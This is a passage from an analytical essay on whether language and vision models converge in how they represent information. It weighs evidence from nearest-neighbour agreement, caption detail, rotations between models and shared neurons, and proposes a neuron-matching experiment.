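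They then gave each shared link a weight that depends on its length in the two models:

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the two lengths after rescaling, and a smaller τ here makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 but 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. In stricter tests, the agreement was weaker, and so was its link with ability.

This supports the conclusion that models agree more on relations than on distances. It is less convincing as evidence of global agreement, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. A single link can connect at most two items to their nearest neighbours, so more than half of the tree's links are nearest-neighbour links.

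### More images and better captions

A set of 1,024 assorted images may contain only a few cars, so both models will probably choose the same ones as neighbours. With millions of images, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by keeping the same 1,024 queries and searching a much larger set:

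| Items searched | Score with k = 10 | Score with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

When k was 1% of the set, the score hardly changed with the set's size. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the measure alone doesn't explain the drop. Koepke and colleagues also point out that Gröger and colleagues counted the nearest 1% as "local" neighbours, which is quite a broad group.

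A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items. The paper says about 800 times, which matches a set of one million. Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. They are right that the result rules out full convergence, but a language model can't match a car's pose when the caption doesn't mention it.

Researchers tested whether missing detail in captions explains why language models agree less with vision models than vision models do with each other. They gave language models captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement with vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), but only 51–58% when measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the rank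 order of all pairwise distances. Missing detail therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share coarse structure and organise fine detail differently. But in the RSA results, agreement reached 77–85% of the vision-only level within classes and about 84% between class averages (0.79 compared with 0.94), so fine detail may not be the only source of disagreement.

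They also found that the trend linking a language model's ability to its agreement with DINOv2 doesn't extend to newer models on most of the benchmarks they tried. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, a line fitted to the models in the original study predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than the newer models' average did.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to the captions. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3 on 1,024 image-caption pairs from each of several datasets. The correlation between a language model's agreement with DINOv3 and its MMLU accuracy was 0.46 with the noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.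 With only 21 models, some of the difference could be chance.

Better captions also raised the scores. DINOv2 and DINOv3 agreed with text-embedding models on more than 30% of neighbours, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. CLIP's own image and text encoders agreed with each other less than the DINO models agreed with the text-embedding models. CLIP is trained to match an image with its caption, which doesn't require both encoders to rank all the other items in the same order.

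Herbst and colleagues used k = 10 with 1,024 items, so their results don't contradict the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found among very close neighbours. Together, the studies suggest that language and vision models share some, but not all, of their similarity structure, and that good captions make the shared part easier to detect.

Even if two models agree on which inputs are similar, that doesn't settle what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this objection using the disjunction problem from philosophy. A state that responds to dogs and also to wolves at dusk might represent dogs and be wrong about the wolves, or it might represent "dogs or wolves at dusk". Comparing patterns of similarity can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

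### What a linear map between models shows

If two models organise information similarly, a simple function might translate one's representations into the other's. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo and colleagues (2022) froze an image encoder and a language model and trained a single linear layer to connect them. The combined system did well at captioning images and answering questions about them, which Huh and colleagues cite as evidence that the models' representations converge.

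The result shows that a text-trained model can use information about the image that a linear layer passes on from the encoder's output. It doesn't show that the two models have the same geometry, because the matrix W in y = Wx can enlarge a direction that hardly matters in the encoder and discard one that matters a lot. The language model then processes y through all of its layers, so it may do much of the translation itself.

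Fitting the training examples is also weak evidence. If there are no more examples than input channels and their input vectors are linearly independent, some W maps them exactly onto any targets, even random ones. Only success on new examples shows that the models share structure.

A rotation is a stricter test because it can't stretch or shear the space. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations between 23 language models and 19 vision transformers that had learned only to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. For each word t, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a language model's tendency to produce it:

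v_t = Jᵀ u_t

Here u_t holds the output weights for the word, and J is the average derivative of the final hidden state with respect to the hidden state at that layer. They did the same for the classes of each vision transformer.

Murphy and Brostow fitted each rotation on nearly 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. When they added a rotated word vector to every patch, the matching class's score rose by 3.10 relative to the other classes, which multiplies its odds by about 20. With shuffled pairings, the score rose by only 0.06. The rotation also worked in the other direction, and the average effect was positive both ways for all 437 pairs of models.

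The agreement is only partial, since a vision transformer's own class vector raised the score by 13.5. But an unrestricted linear map raised it by only 3.68, so the more constrained rotation keeps most of what a linear map can transfer. About two-thirds of the increase from the rotation also went to closely related classes, which again suggests that the models' representations match better on broad categories than on details.

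These vision transformers saw no text, but they learned from categories that people had chosen and named. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without such labels, and by this method they agreed with language models less than a baseline with random blocks did. The labels may therefore provide some of the shared structure. The DINO models' hidden states still resemble those of language models, so the difference seems to be in how changes to those states affect the output.

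### Do they share neurons?

A language model's neurons can respond to images even if the model was trained only on text. Schwettmann and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, fed images to a frozen language model through one trained linear layer. The vectors from that layer didn't correspond to words describing the image. Deeper in the model, neurons in the feed-forward blocks responded to particular visual content and made related words more likely. Changing these neurons affected the captions the model wrote.

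This shows that a language model can reuse neurons it learned from text. But the linear layer had learned to produce inputs that activate the language model in useful ways, so the experiment doesn't show that the image encoder has matching neurons.

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with vision-language models. The researchers counted a row or column of a weight matrix as an active neuron if removing it changed the model's output by more than a threshold on every test input. The language models solved maths problems in text, and the vision-language models solved geometry problems with pictures.

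Of the 6,312 neurons active in Qwen2.5-Math-7B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4,703 (74.5%) were active in both. Another 667 were active only in the maths model, and 942 only in the vision-language model. Most of the shared neurons were in the matrices that compute attention keys.

In three vision-language models, switching off the shared neurons reduced accuracy to 0.0% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers reduced accuracy less. The shared neurons are clearly important, but this doesn't show that they are specifically for reasoning. MathVista includes multiple-choice questions, so even guessing would score above zero, which suggests that the models stopped giving usable answers.

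We would also expect this overlap because both models started from Qwen2.5 language models and then received different training. They inherited the neurons they share, just as vision-language models inherit the channels that hold massive activations. Convergence would require two models to start from different random weights and learn matching neurons independently.

Cui and colleagues also report some overlap between models built on different language models. This could be evidence of convergence, but that depends largely on how they match the neurons, because there is no reason to expect neuron 500 in one model to correspond to neuron 500 in another that started from different weights.

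*Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found small groups of attention heads associated with tasks such as recognising objects or doing arithmetic. Removing them usually harmed performance much more than removing random heads. All of these heads were in vision-language models, so the study doesn't show whether separately trained language and image models develop the same ones.

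Evidence of shared neurons and attention heads is stronger within a single domain. Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that started from different random weights. They recorded every neuron on the same text and found that only 1–5% had close counterparts in the other models. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found induction heads in language models of many sizes. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, these attention heads help predict "B". Huh and colleagues cite work on "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of image models.

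None of these studies matches a neuron, head or circuit in a language model with one in an independently trained image model. The closest evidence is the rotation experiment, but it matches directions in the hidden state, each of which can involve many neurons. Since few neurons match even between copies of GPT-2 that differ only in their starting weights, I expect fewer matches between a language model and an image model.

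One could test this by recording neuron activations in DINOv2 on images and in a text-only language model on their captions. Researchers would match neurons between the models using half of the image-caption pairs, then check whether the matches hold on the other half better than they do with shuffled captions. If they do, removing a matched neuron from each model should impair the same concept in both.

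Testing register neurons this way would require matching individual tokens as well as whole images, because these neurons respond to a few patches that may have little to do with the caption. An especially interesting question is whether register neurons have counterparts among the language-model neurons that produce massive activations.
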